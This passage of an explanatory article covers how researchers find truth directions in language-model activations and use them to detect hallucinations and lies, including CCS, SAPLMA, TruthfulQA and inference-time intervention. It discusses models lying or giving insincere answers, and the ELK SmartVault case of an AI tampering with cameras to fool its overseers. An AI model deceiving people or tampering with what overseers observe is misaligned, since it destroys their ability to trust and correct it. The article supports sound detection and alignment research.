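# Truth directions in language models and their use in hallucination detection

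## What does it mean for a model to believe one thing and say another?

A truth direction is a line in a language model's internal activation space along which true and false statements separate. The search for such directions began in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Alignment researchers wanted to learn what a model takes to be true when they could not trust what it wrote. Mainstream machine learning researchers then used much the same tools to flag wrong answers, usually under the name of hallucination detection. The two tasks differ, since a model can give a wrong answer because it has the facts wrong or despite having them right. The main question about the newer detectors is whether they still separate what a model believes from what it asserts. "Belief" here means whatever the model internally represents as true, though whether that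 deserves the name is disputed.

### Activations, probes and AUROC

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's vector, partly by mixing in information from other tokens. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation, or hidden state. Llama 2 7B, a small open model that Meta released in 2023, has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 numbers. The model computes its next word from the last layer's activations, but activations can also carry information that never appears in the words.

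A single number in that list rarely means much by itself. A probe tests whether some property is readable from the list as a whole. To build one for truth, a researcher might take a thousand statements, half of them true, run each through the model, and save the activation at the last token of some chosen layer. The researcher then fits a small classifier that predicts "true" or "false" from the saved activations. The model's own weights stay as they were. A linear probe is the plainest version:

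$$p = \sigma(\theta \cdot h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $\theta$ is a list of weights of the same length, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. Geometrically, $\theta$ is an arrow in activation space, and the probe measures how far along the arrow each activation lies. If the activations for true statements cluster towards one end and those for false statements towards the other, $\theta$ is a truth direction. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) uses a probe of this form. The probe is appealing partly because it is too simple to work out the answer alone, so if it succeeds, the activation must already contain the information in an accessible form.

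Researchers usually score a detector by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Suppose a detector of wrong answers gives three wrong answers the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two right answers 0.6 and 0.2. The wrong answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC is useful for comparing methods because it doesn't require choosing a threshold for flagging answers. But its meaning depends on what the researchers counted as a positive case, so two papers can report the same AUROC for detectors of different things.

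### Truthful and honest

The vocabulary for distinguishing what a model believes from what it says comes largely from Owain Evans and colleagues, who proposed standards for AI speech in *Truthful AI* (2021). In a related call for research, Evans defines a system as truthful to the degree that it avoids false statements, and as honest if it asserts only what it believes. Judging honesty therefore requires comparing the output with the inside of the model rather than with the world.

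Honesty and truthfulness can occur separately. An honest system that believes the Earth is flat will say something false if it tells people so. A system with the same belief might say the Earth is round because that answer does better on science quizzes, which would make it truthful but dishonest. A system can also be truthful with little knowledge, since it says nothing false if it answers vaguely or refuses to answer.

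### One question, five cases

The possible combinations of what a model believes and what it says are easier to see with a question that has a common wrong answer. The capital of Australia is Canberra, but many people would say Sydney, which is bigger and more famous.

| Case | The model believes | The model says | Truthful? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest truth | Canberra | Canberra | Yes | Yes |
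| Lie | Canberra | Sydney | No | No |
| Honest error | Sydney | Sydney | No | Yes |
| Insincere truth | Sydney | Canberra | Yes | No |
| Guess | Nothing settled | Either city | Only by luck | No, unless it admits to guessing |

In the broad sense, a model lies whenever it asserts something false that it internally represents as false, even without malice. The user may have asked for a wrong answer, which leads to what Evans calls an "obedient" falsehood, or the model may be continuing a pattern of wrong answers in the prompt. Some authors use the word only when there is intent to deceive. *Truthful AI* puts "lies" in quotation marks in its abstract and describes them as falsehoods that are actively selected for. This description doesn't mention belief, so it can be used even if nobody can measure belief.

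Training could produce an insincere truth, in which a model says something true that it believes is false. Suppose graders rewarded a model for answering "Canberra" to the single question "What is the capital of Australia?", while the rest of its computation still treats Sydney as the capital. If asked to plan a visit to the national parliament, the model might book a hotel in Sydney.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) document an example of a guess in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. It seems strained to say that the model believed any of them. They argue that no pattern connects people to their birthdays, so a model that met a birthday once in training, or never, has nothing to generalise from. They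 make this precise by treating the model as a classifier that counts a statement as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. The rate at which the model generates errors is at least about twice the rate at which this classifier makes mistakes, with corrections that are small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones, as they do for birthdays, which each have 364 wrong dates. The result gives a rule of thumb for arbitrary facts like these. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training on text, should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong.

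Someone who reads only the output, "Canberra" or "Sydney", cannot tell which of the five cases produced it. A detector with access to activations might do better, but which cases it separates depends on what it tracks. A detector of wrong answers groups the lie with the honest error and the unlucky guess. A detector of belief groups the lie with the honest truth, because in both the model represents Canberra as the capital. A detector of dishonesty should flag the lie and the insincere truth. A measure of uncertainty should flag the guess, lucky or not, but miss a confident honest error.

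Test data can hide these differences completely. If a test set contains only honest truths and lies, every false answer in it is also dishonest. A detector of falsehood and a detector of dishonesty then get the same AUROC, and the researcher cannot tell from the score which one they have built. Distinguishing the two detectors requires test data that includes honest errors.

### Why alignment researchers wanted access to belief

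Burns and colleagues argue that the common training objectives don't reliably push models towards true output. If they are right, there is more reason to look inside the models. A model that learns to imitate human text may repeat common misconceptions, the kind of error that the TruthfulQA benchmark collects. A model rewarded for engagement may learn to write compelling falsehoods. Human raters who reward answers that look true will also reward false ones whenever they can't spot the mistake. These problems come from the objective rather than from a lack of ability, so Burns and colleagues expect that scaling models up probably won't solve them alone. A larger model could know more of the right answers and still not give them more often.

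Exam-style grading also rewards guessing. Kalai and colleagues point out that most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday then earns 1/365 of a point on average, while admitting ignorance earns zero. Developers who tune a model to score well on these benchmarks are therefore training it to answer as if it knows when it doesn't.

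Anyone can look up the capital of Australia, but alignment researchers worried about cases where nobody can check the output, because an advanced system's actions have consequences too complicated or too slow for a human to evaluate. Evans suggests that if such a system honestly reported what it expected its actions to do, developers could build that report into the training signal.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives the best-known version of the problem. It describes the SmartVault, an imaginary building full of sensors and machinery that an AI operates to protect a diamond. The AI's core is a predictor, which takes camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then picks actions whose predicted footage looks good to humans. Some of those actions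 might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would still look fine. The predictor must somehow represent the tampering, or it could not have predicted the footage correctly. The developers therefore add a reporter, an extra output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on simple scenes where humans know the answer, but two different kinds of reporter would pass that training perfectly. One, the direct translator, converts the predictor's representation of the situation into human terms, while the other, the human simulator, works out what a person watching the footage would conclude. Their answers match on every scene that people understand and differ once the tampering is good enough to fool people, which is when the developers need the reporter. ARC describes the core difficulty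 as learning to map an AI's model of the world onto a human's.

A linear probe is about the simplest reporter one could build. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, from the research group EleutherAI, describes the goal of this work as finding patterns in a network's activations that robustly track the true state of the world when its output is untrusted. But a probe has the same ambiguity as other reporters. If a researcher trains it only on facts that people generally get right, "true" and "what people would call true" fit the labels equally well.

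### What "hallucination" means

Hallucination research began with a different concern, that generated text could depart from its source. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), the term came into the field through machine translation, where it meant translations unrelated to the original sentence. Work on summarisation then settled on a distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations, which *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) illustrates with vaccines. If an article says that the first Ebola vaccine was approved in 2019 and the summary says 2021, the hallucination is intrinsic because the summary contradicts its source. If the summary adds that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, which the article never mentions, the hallucination is extrinsic, even though the added statement may well be true.

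Chatbots often answer without a source document, and definitions of hallucination have widened to cover this. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, distinguish factuality hallucinations, which conflict with real-world facts or can't be verified against them, from faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the user's instructions or the supplied context, or contradict themselves. Saying that Thomas Edison invented the telephone is a factuality hallucination, while answering a question that the user wanted translated into Spanish is a faithfulness hallucination. A later survey, *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), repeats both pairs of terms. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a more formal definition: a model hallucinates if, however much training it has had, its output is still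 incorrect for at least one input. By that standard, probably every real model hallucinates. Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations more simply, as plausible falsehoods.

None of these definitions refers to belief. They compare output with the world, with a source or with other output, so a wrong answer of "Sydney" gets the same label whether the model was lying, mistaken or guessing. That grouping is sensible for someone who will act on the answer. But a detector trained and scored on such labels can reach a high AUROC without detecting anything about what the model believes. Evans, writing from an alignment perspective, used "hallucination" more narrowly, for falsehoods that arise when a model fails to fit its training text, and contrasted these with imitative falsehoods, which a model produces because people often write them. If a model said "Sydney" because it had learned a common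 human mistake, the answer would not count as a hallucination in that sense.

Liu and colleagues come closest to bringing belief back into the definition of hallucination. They want every study to specify a reference world that fixes what is true, the part of that world available to the model, and a rule for settling conflicts between sources. Under their formula, an output is a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false in the reference world. But their accompanying argument reserves the word for errors that come from a wrong internal picture of the world, and excludes cases where the model may know it is uncertain but training has taught it to sound confident. The formula has no term for that internal picture. So if a model represents Canberra as the capital of Australia but says "Sydney", its output is a hallucination under the formula but not under the argument.

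## How is a truth direction found in a model's activations?

A truth probe trained on people's labels may learn only what people would call true. Burns and colleagues therefore looked for a truth direction without labels. Most later researchers went back to labels, which give higher accuracy, but they then needed other evidence that the direction tracked truth rather than something correlated with it.

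### Contrast-consistent search

Burns and colleagues' method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on logical consistency instead of the labels used to train an ordinary probe. "Yes" and "no" can't both be correct answers to a clear-cut question. So if a model represents truth in its activations, that representation should flip when a statement is replaced with its negation. CCS searches for a direction that behaves this way.

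The researcher writes out several hundred yes-or-no questions, each once with either answer, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Each of these contrast pairs has one true text and one false text, and the researcher doesn't need to know which is which. Other tasks can also supply contrast pairs, such as a film review followed by "positive" and the same review followed by "negative".

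The researcher then runs each text through the model and saves the activation at its last token. Within a pair, the two activations differ because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and because one is true and the other false. A probe could give opposite outputs for the two texts in every pair just by detecting the word "Yes". To prevent this, Burns and colleagues subtract the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and the average "No" activation from each "No" activation. Suppose the first number in an activation is 5 after "Yes" and −5 after "No", and the second is 1 for true texts and −1 for false ones. If half the "Yes" texts are true, the "Yes" average is (5, 0) and the "No" average is (−5, 0). After the subtraction, the first number is always 0, and only the second, which tracks truth, still varies.

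The probe has the linear form described earlier, $p = \sigma(\theta \cdot h + b)$. It gives the "Yes" text a probability $p^+$ of being true and the "No" text a probability $p^-$. Training adjusts $\theta$ and $b$ to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the pairs:

$$L = \underbrace{\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2}_{\text{consistency}} + \underbrace{\min(p^+, p^-)^2}_{\text{confidence}}$$

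The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. If the probe gives $p^+ = 0.9$ and $p^- = 0.2$, the consistency term is $(0.9 - (1 - 0.2))^2 = 0.01$ and the confidence term is $0.2^2 = 0.04$, so the loss is 0.05. The confidence term is needed because a probe that assigns 0.5 to every text is useless but has a consistency term of zero. Adding the confidence term raises its loss to $0.5^2 = 0.25$. A probe could bring the confidence term to zero by assigning both texts a probability of 0, but its consistency term would then be 1. Burns and colleagues train the probe from ten random starting points and keep the run with the lowest loss. To answer a question, they average $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$, which in the example gives "yes" a probability of 0.85.

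The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". A probe that gave the same pair 0.2 and 0.9 would also have a loss of 0.05 but would give the opposite answer. Burns and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring each test set both ways and reporting the better accuracy, so their figures can't fall below 50% and depend slightly on labels. They also suggest using logic to identify the ends. If two statements fall at opposite ends of the direction, one of them should be false, so joining them with "and" makes a false statement. The joined statement should then fall at the false end. This works only if the model can handle "and", and they left it as a proposal.

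*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested CCS with the better of its two signs and at its best layer, but CCS still reached only 63.0% on TruthfulQA, against 90.9% for a newer label-free method. Choosing the sign once may also not be enough. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), CCS probes that did well on questions without any context often scored below chance on generic factual questions in longer conversations, meaning they were wrong more often than right.

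The loss is also less specific to truth than it looks. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) points out that consistency should be expected of any two-valued property, and other researchers have proved that features unrelated to truth can satisfy the loss.

### Did the method find more than the model's own answers?

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, which included film and product reviews, news topics, story endings and common-sense questions. They rephrased each dataset in about nine ways. They compared CCS with the model's own preferred answer, calibrated by shifting the cut-off so that each of the two answers came up half the time. They left the model T0 out of the averages because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. Over the other five models, the calibrated outputs were right 67.2% of the time and CCS 71.2%. Logistic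 regression trained with labels, which they treated as a ceiling, reached 83.7%.

The four-point gain was uneven across models. CCS was almost 13 points more accurate than the outputs of T5, which accounts for more than half of the total gain across the five models, but two points less accurate than the outputs of RoBERTa. GPT-J was the only one of the six models with the purely left-to-right design of today's chatbots, and CCS scored 61.7% on it, compared with 78.1% for the labelled probe. However, the accuracy of CCS varied only about half as much between phrasings as the accuracy of the models' outputs.

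The direction also worked across tasks. A CCS probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on the other datasets, slightly better than probes trained and tested on the same dataset. The probe is therefore unlikely to have relied on a quirk of one dataset, such as "Yes" being right more often than "No". Burns and colleagues also found the direction with a simple method. They subtracted the two activations in each pair and took the line along which these differences varied most, which gave 70.1% accuracy.

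None of these results separates belief from assertion. When a model says what it represents as true, a probe that detects its belief and a probe that detects its upcoming answer give the same result, so either would score well. Burns and colleagues came closer with a version of DeBERTa whose outputs carried little information about the answer, because the prompt did not call for the model to predict it. CCS still classified Amazon reviews with 93.7% accuracy, compared with 71.6% for the best method they found that used the outputs. Activations can therefore hold information that the output lacks, but in a lie the output must also contradict that information.

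They tried to produce such a contradiction with a misleading prefix. Before each question, they placed a series of absurd answers, including that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon and that telescopes work by eye beams. A model trained to imitate text might continue the pattern and answer wrongly even if it still represented the right answer. The accuracy of the calibrated outputs of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This result helps distinguish belief from assertion, because a probe's accuracy should have fallen along with that of the outputs if it read the upcoming answer, but not if it read the model's belief.

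The evidence is weaker than it looks from those numbers. The prefix substantially misled only one of the six models, UnifiedQA, and GPT-J's outputs improved. Burns and colleagues also report that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so the prompt may have hurt UnifiedQA because it was strange rather than because it was false. On film reviews, UnifiedQA's most likely words after the prefix were mostly irrelevant, and many were numbers. Burns and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was imitating the prefix, but it could also mean that the model had lost track of the task.

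The result also depends on which activations the probe uses. UnifiedQA has an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which writes the answer. The robust score came from encoder activations. With decoder activations, CCS dropped from 81.0% to 73.5%, nearly as large a drop as the one in the model's outputs. Activations closer to the output seem to reflect more of what the model is about to say. Burns and colleagues didn't test a model that was actively lying, because they knew of no set-up for doing so, but they proposed lie detection as a future stress test.

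### SAPLMA and the true-false dataset

Training on labelled sentences avoids the sign problem, because the labels specify which sentences are true. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a classifier this way and called it SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction based on Language Model Activations). They argue that a model needs some internal notion of truth to predict text well. For example, a likely continuation of "The sun orbits the Earth" is that people used to believe this, while text that starts with "The Earth orbits the sun" may go on to discuss the other planets.

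A language model could state a falsehood without any motive to deceive, because it writes one token at a time and can't take a token back. "Pluto is the smallest" is a plausible opening, because Pluto was once considered the smallest planet, but few true sentences begin that way. GPT-4 completed it by calling Pluto the smallest dwarf planet in the solar system, though Pluto is one of the two largest. A model could thus write an error and represent the sentence as false only after finishing it.

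Azaria and Mitchell needed sentences clearly labeled true or false on several unrelated topics, so they built a dataset of 6,084 sentences about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For the first five topics, they filled in templates from tables. For example, they turned the true sentence "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" into a false one by replacing 1 with 34, a value from another row. For scientific facts, they asked ChatGPT for well-known facts and their opposites, and two people checked the results.

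SAPLMA is a classifier that passes the 4,096 numbers of one activation through three small layers of artificial neurons to produce a single output between 0 and 1. It is nonlinear, so it doesn't yield a truth direction, though people often discuss it alongside linear probes. Azaria and Mitchell trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it couldn't succeed by memorising facts such as which cities are in which countries.

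Their original figures come from two small models that are now well out of date. On Llama 2 7B, the middle layer had the highest average accuracy, 83%, ranging from 92% on cities to 69% on chemical elements. On OPT-6.7b, an older model from Meta, the best layer averaged 71%. Prompting OPT with a few labelled examples to judge the next statement gave about 54%. The same classifier got 54% on activations from BERT, a much smaller model, which suggests that it couldn't identify true statements from their wording alone. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, repeated the experiment and got almost identical results.

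Sentences that a model wrote itself were harder to classify. Azaria and Mitchell had OPT write 245 factual sentences, which three people then checked. SAPLMA classified at best 64% of them correctly, although its AUROC was better, at 0.76. It labelled about 70% of the sentences true when only about half were. A stricter cut-off, chosen on a labelled portion of the same sentences, raised the accuracy to 71%. Servedio and colleagues tested SAPLMA on answers to trivia questions. They asked a model each question ten times and kept the questions that it got right about half the time. Even when they retrained SAPLMA on answers of this kind, its average accuracy stayed between 55% and 60%. But these are the questions on which the model is closest to guessing, so the low score might mean that it had no settled belief for a classifier to find. Researchers still use SAPLMA as a baseline, for example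 in *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026).

The title of Azaria and Mitchell's paper refers to lying, but their labels record only whether a sentence is true. In the main experiment, the model only reads sentences generated from tables, so it asserts nothing and has no opportunity to lie. In the smaller experiment, OPT does make assertions, but nobody established what it believed, so a false sentence could be a lie, an honest error or a guess. Azaria and Mitchell argue that testing on held-out topics forces the classifier to pick up the model's "internal belief". Such testing does rule out cues that work on only one topic, but the labels still describe the world rather than what the model believes. If Llama 2 had the wrong atomic number for some element, a classifier that read its belief perfectly would be marked wrong.

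*Localizing Lying in Llama* (2023) shows what is needed to study lying with the same sentences. It kept only statements that a smaller Llama 2 model judged correctly with a probability above 85%, then instructed the 70-billion-parameter version to lie about them. The filter makes it likely that the model knows the fact, and the instruction gives it a reason to assert the opposite, whereas Azaria and Mitchell's labels don't establish either condition.

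### Two ways to draw the arrow

A linear probe trained on labels does give a direction, and there are two common ways to get one. Suppose activations had only two numbers each, with true statements at (2, 1) and (3, 2) and false statements at (0, 1) and (1, 0). The difference of means is the simpler method. The true points average (2.5, 1.5) and the false points average (0.5, 0.5), so the arrow from the false average to the true one is

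$$\theta = (2.5, 1.5) - (0.5, 0.5) = (2, 1)$$

Multiplying each of a point's coordinates by the arrow's matching coordinate and adding the products gives the point's score. The true points score $2 \times 2 + 1 \times 1 = 5$ and $2 \times 3 + 1 \times 2 = 8$, and the false points score 1 and 2. The point midway between the average of the true points and the average of the false points scores 4, so labeling every statement that scores above 4 as true classifies all four correctly.

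Logistic regression instead adjusts $\theta$ and $b$ step by step to maximize the probability the probe gives to the correct labels. When a straight line can separate the two groups, the probe's boundary approaches the line that leaves the widest gap between them. Here that is the line where the two numbers add up to 2, and its arrow is (1, 1). Along (1, 1) the true points score 3 and 5 and both false points score 1, so this probe also classifies all four points correctly. The two arrows are about 18 degrees apart, but the probes can't be ranked by their accuracy on these points.

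Marks and Tegmark (2023) argue in *The Geometry of Truth* that the difference of means often captures how the model itself represents truth better than logistic regression does. Suppose the activations also encode another property, such as how formal a sentence is, along a direction that partly overlaps with the truth direction. Logistic regression will tilt its direction away from the overlap, because the other property interferes with its classifications. The tilt makes it more accurate on similar data, but moves it away from the model's truth direction. The difference of means avoids this tilt if the other property is equally common among true and false statements, because subtracting the averages then cancels it out.

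### Marks and Tegmark's tests

Marks and Tegmark tested Llama 2 models of three sizes on easy statements, such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine" or "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'". They chose facts that the models would almost certainly know, so that a failure would reflect how the models represent truth rather than gaps in their knowledge. They defined truth as the factuality of a statement. They didn't study deception, or compliance such as a model saying that Paris is in Egypt because a user asked for a wrong answer.

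Marks and Tegmark used two prompts that differed by one word to find out where in the model to look. In one, the model had to label the claim that Chicago is in Canada as true or false. The other replaced Chicago with Toronto, which makes the claim true. They ran the false prompt repeatedly, each time swapping in a single activation from the true prompt, and measured how far the model's output moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Swaps mattered at the city's name, at the end of the statement, and at the end of the prompt, where the model was about to answer. The activations at the end of the statement seemed most likely to represent whether the claim was true, so the researchers trained their probes on those.

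They then trained each probe on one kind of statement and tested it on others. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, a probe trained only on number comparisons, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", classified the Spanish translations as true or false with over 95% accuracy. This held for logistic regression, the difference of means and CCS. The two kinds of statement have little in common apart from being true or false. Transfer was weaker in the smallest model and for some kinds of statement, notably those containing "not".

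A probe might still be tracking how probable a text is, since true sentences are often more predictable. Negated statements help test this because the more probable ones are often false. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-parameter model assigned "France" the highest probability of any country, which makes the sentence false. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on text with no factual content that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. These probes did well on datasets where true statements were also probable, but worse than chance on some where true statements were improbable. The truth probes therefore relied on something beyond probability.

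A probe's accuracy can show that activations contain information about truth, but the model might not use that information. To test whether it does, Marks and Tegmark added each probe's truth direction to the activations of false statements about Spanish words, and subtracted it from those of true ones, before the model labelled each statement "TRUE" or "FALSE". They measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means that the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it normally does true ones, or true statements "FALSE" as confidently as it normally does false ones. Suppose the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE" averages −0.6 for false statements and 0.6 for true ones. If adding the direction raises the average for false statements to 0.42, the increase is 1.02. Dividing this by the original gap of 1.2 between the averages gives an effect of 0.85.

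| Probe and training data | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, cities and negations | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| CCS, cities and negations | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Difference of means, cities and negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Difference of means, likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

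In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction found by difference of means had a much larger effect than those found by the other two methods, even though all three methods classified these statements about equally well. So probes with similar accuracy can find directions that differ greatly in their effect on the model. The gap was smaller in the larger model, and it disappeared when the directions were used to make the model treat true statements as false.

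In the bottom row of the table, a direction fitted to text with no factual content moved the smaller model's verdict on false statements by 0.70, more than either logistic regression or CCS did with factual training data. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this may be because probability and truth are strongly correlated (0.95) for the Spanish statements, but they leave open why the effect was so strong. The result weakens the causal evidence, because changing a model's verdict on these statements evidently doesn't require a direction that tracks truth. The experiment also tests only how a model labels someone else's statement, so it doesn't show that the direction governs what the model asserts when it answers a question itself.

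### Which probe researchers use now

Neither linear method is consistently better. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) compared them on Llama 3.3 70B and chose logistic regression because it generalized best across the kinds of truth it tested. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) chose the difference of means because tuned probes generalized less well when the answer format changed.

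Jang and colleagues also ran a cleaner version of the misleading-prefix test. They had models answer questions and then judge whether each proposed answer was correct, and they fitted a difference-of-means probe to the activations just before the verdict. The probe's AUROC was 0.815. They then asked whether the same answer was *incorrect*, so a consistent model would answer "No" where it had answered "Yes". The models' own verdicts then had an AUROC of only 0.665, and the probe's AUROC fell to 0.650. The proposed answers hadn't changed, so new facts can't explain the drop.

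To repair the probe, Jang and colleagues borrowed the idea of paired texts from CCS. They gave a model the same input under two different instructions, subtracted one activation from the other, and repeated this over many inputs and instructions. The differences lay mostly along typically about eight directions, which reflect how the model has to phrase its verdict. Finding these directions takes no labels, and they left the reversed correctness question out of this step. Removing the probe's component along these directions raised its AUROC on that question to 0.802, close to the 0.805 of a probe trained with labels on the reversed question.

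When the reversed question led a model to contradict its earlier judgement, the repaired probe still agreed with that judgement. This is better evidence than the UnifiedQA result that a model's activations can still encode its judgement when its output contradicts it. But these models erred because they mishandled a reversed question, and the set-up gave them no reason to mislead anyone.

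## What did steering along truth directions show on TruthfulQA?

The TruthfulQA benchmark collects questions about common misconceptions, which tend to draw false answers from language models. A model's training text contains the wrong answers many times and probably contains the right ones too, so researchers can use these questions to test whether the model's activations represent truths that its answers leave out. In 2023, two research groups used the benchmark to argue that they do. Both groups also tried steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations while it runs to change its output.

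### A benchmark of common misconceptions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) distinguishes two reasons why a language model might produce a falsehood. The first is that it hasn't learned its training text well enough. For example, GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, gave 14812 as the product of 1241 and 123, when the correct answer is 152,643. The second is that the false answer is likely given the training text, which the paper calls an imitative falsehood. Asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, GPT-3 answered that you may develop arthritis, as many people would. Larger models should multiply more accurately but also produce more imitative falsehoods.

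The benchmark has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law, conspiracies and fiction. Lin and colleagues tested a first batch on GPT-3 and dropped the questions it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then used that experience to write another 380, which they did not test. Their standard of truth is literal, so "Libras have friendly personalities" counts as false even though it is true within astrology.

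TruthfulQA counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that always replied "I have no comment" would get a perfect score for truth. Lin and colleagues therefore also score whether each answer is informative. Human judges did the original scoring, and Lin and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3, called GPT-judge, to reproduce the verdicts on truth. It matched them 90–96% of the time on answers from models not seen in training.

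TruthfulQA also has a multiple-choice version. In its original form, the researcher computes the probability the model assigns to each reference answer as a continuation of the question, rather than asking the model to choose one. In the variant called MC1, the model gets the point if it assigns the one true answer a higher probability than each of the four or five false ones.

In the original tests, the best-performing model was GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged accuracy. It was truthful on 58% of questions, compared with 94% for a human participant who could use the internet. Only 21% of its answers were both truthful and informative, compared with 87% of the human's. Larger models were generally less truthful. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest answered that you would have seven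 years of bad luck.

Odd phrasing alone is a poor explanation for the larger models' errors, because they did better than small ones on questions with the same syntax and no misconception behind them. The scores don't show whether a model that predicts seven years of bad luck represents the claim as false, which would make its answer a lie in the broad sense rather than an honest error. Lin and colleagues remark in a footnote that interpretability research could not yet settle systematically whether a model "knows" an answer.

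### How the benchmark has aged

Larger models no longer tend to do worse on TruthfulQA. Lin, Chua and Evans (2025), in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, report that the most capable models now often score highest, and that scores seem to rise with size even before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They estimate that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model they tested, is probably close to human level. They say a good score requires both background knowledge and a "truthful orientation". If every developer instilled that orientation, the remaining differences between models would mostly be in knowledge.

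Lin, Chua and Evans revised TruthfulQA mainly to fix its multiple-choice test. Researchers had started showing models all the options at once, and because many false answers paraphrase one another, a model could do well by picking the odd one out. The new version offers one true and one false answer. Nearly all models did better on it than on the old one. Lin, Chua and Evans take this as a sign that models hadn't been exploiting the extra options much and that earlier results are probably still valid.

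The new version also has shortcuts. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model on half of the answer pairs with the questions removed, and it picked the true answer in 83% of the other half. Some of that accuracy could come from real knowledge, since a model can often judge a full-sentence answer without the question. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, avoided this problem by giving a classifier only six features of style, such as the number of negations, the amount of hedging and the length. Its accuracy was 68.9%. Most of the signal came from negation. According to the paper's project page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. This is hard to avoid in a collection of misconceptions, because the true answer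 is often "no" or "nothing happens".

In a further experiment, Namjoo and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each of nine models' activations to tell TruthfulQA's true answers from its false ones. They then tested the classifiers on 131 new questions about misconceptions, in which the false answer had the style typical of TruthfulQA's true answers and the true answer was a bare positive statement. Five of the nine classifiers scored below 50%. The one for Llama-3.2-3B scored only 26.7%, compared with 63.4% on ordinary factual questions. When they retrained it after removing 314 of the 790 answer pairs to balance the style, its accuracy on the reversed questions rose to 45.0%. So a linear classifier trained on activations from TruthfulQA can rely heavily on the style typical of true answers.

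Recent models may also have memorised some of TruthfulQA's questions. *BenchMarker* (2026), an audit of multiple-choice tests, found 47% of the benchmark's items online. Despite these problems, TruthfulQA is still in use, and Namjoo and colleagues describe it as the de facto test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

### Inference-time intervention

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, started from the idea that models sometimes represent the truth internally but still write false answers. On TruthfulQA, a probe reading the activations of LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, was about 40 percentage points more accurate than the model's written answers. This difference somewhat overstates the support for the idea, because a probe sorting answers into true and false gets about half of them right by guessing, while a model writing freely has no such baseline.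 The probe also only has to recognise a true answer that somebody else has written.

Li and colleagues' method works on attention heads, the parts of each layer that bring in information from other tokens. LLaMA-7B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, and each head produces 128 numbers per token. They joined every TruthfulQA question to each of its reference answers, which gave 5,918 pairs. They ran these through the model, saved every head's output at the last token, and trained one linear probe per head on four-fifths of the data. Many of the 1,024 probes did no better than chance on the remaining fifth, but the best, in the 14th layer, reached 83.3% accuracy.

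They then kept the $K$ heads with the most accurate probes and shifted the output of each along a truth direction:

$$z_h \;\rightarrow\; z_h + \alpha\,\sigma_h\,\theta_h$$

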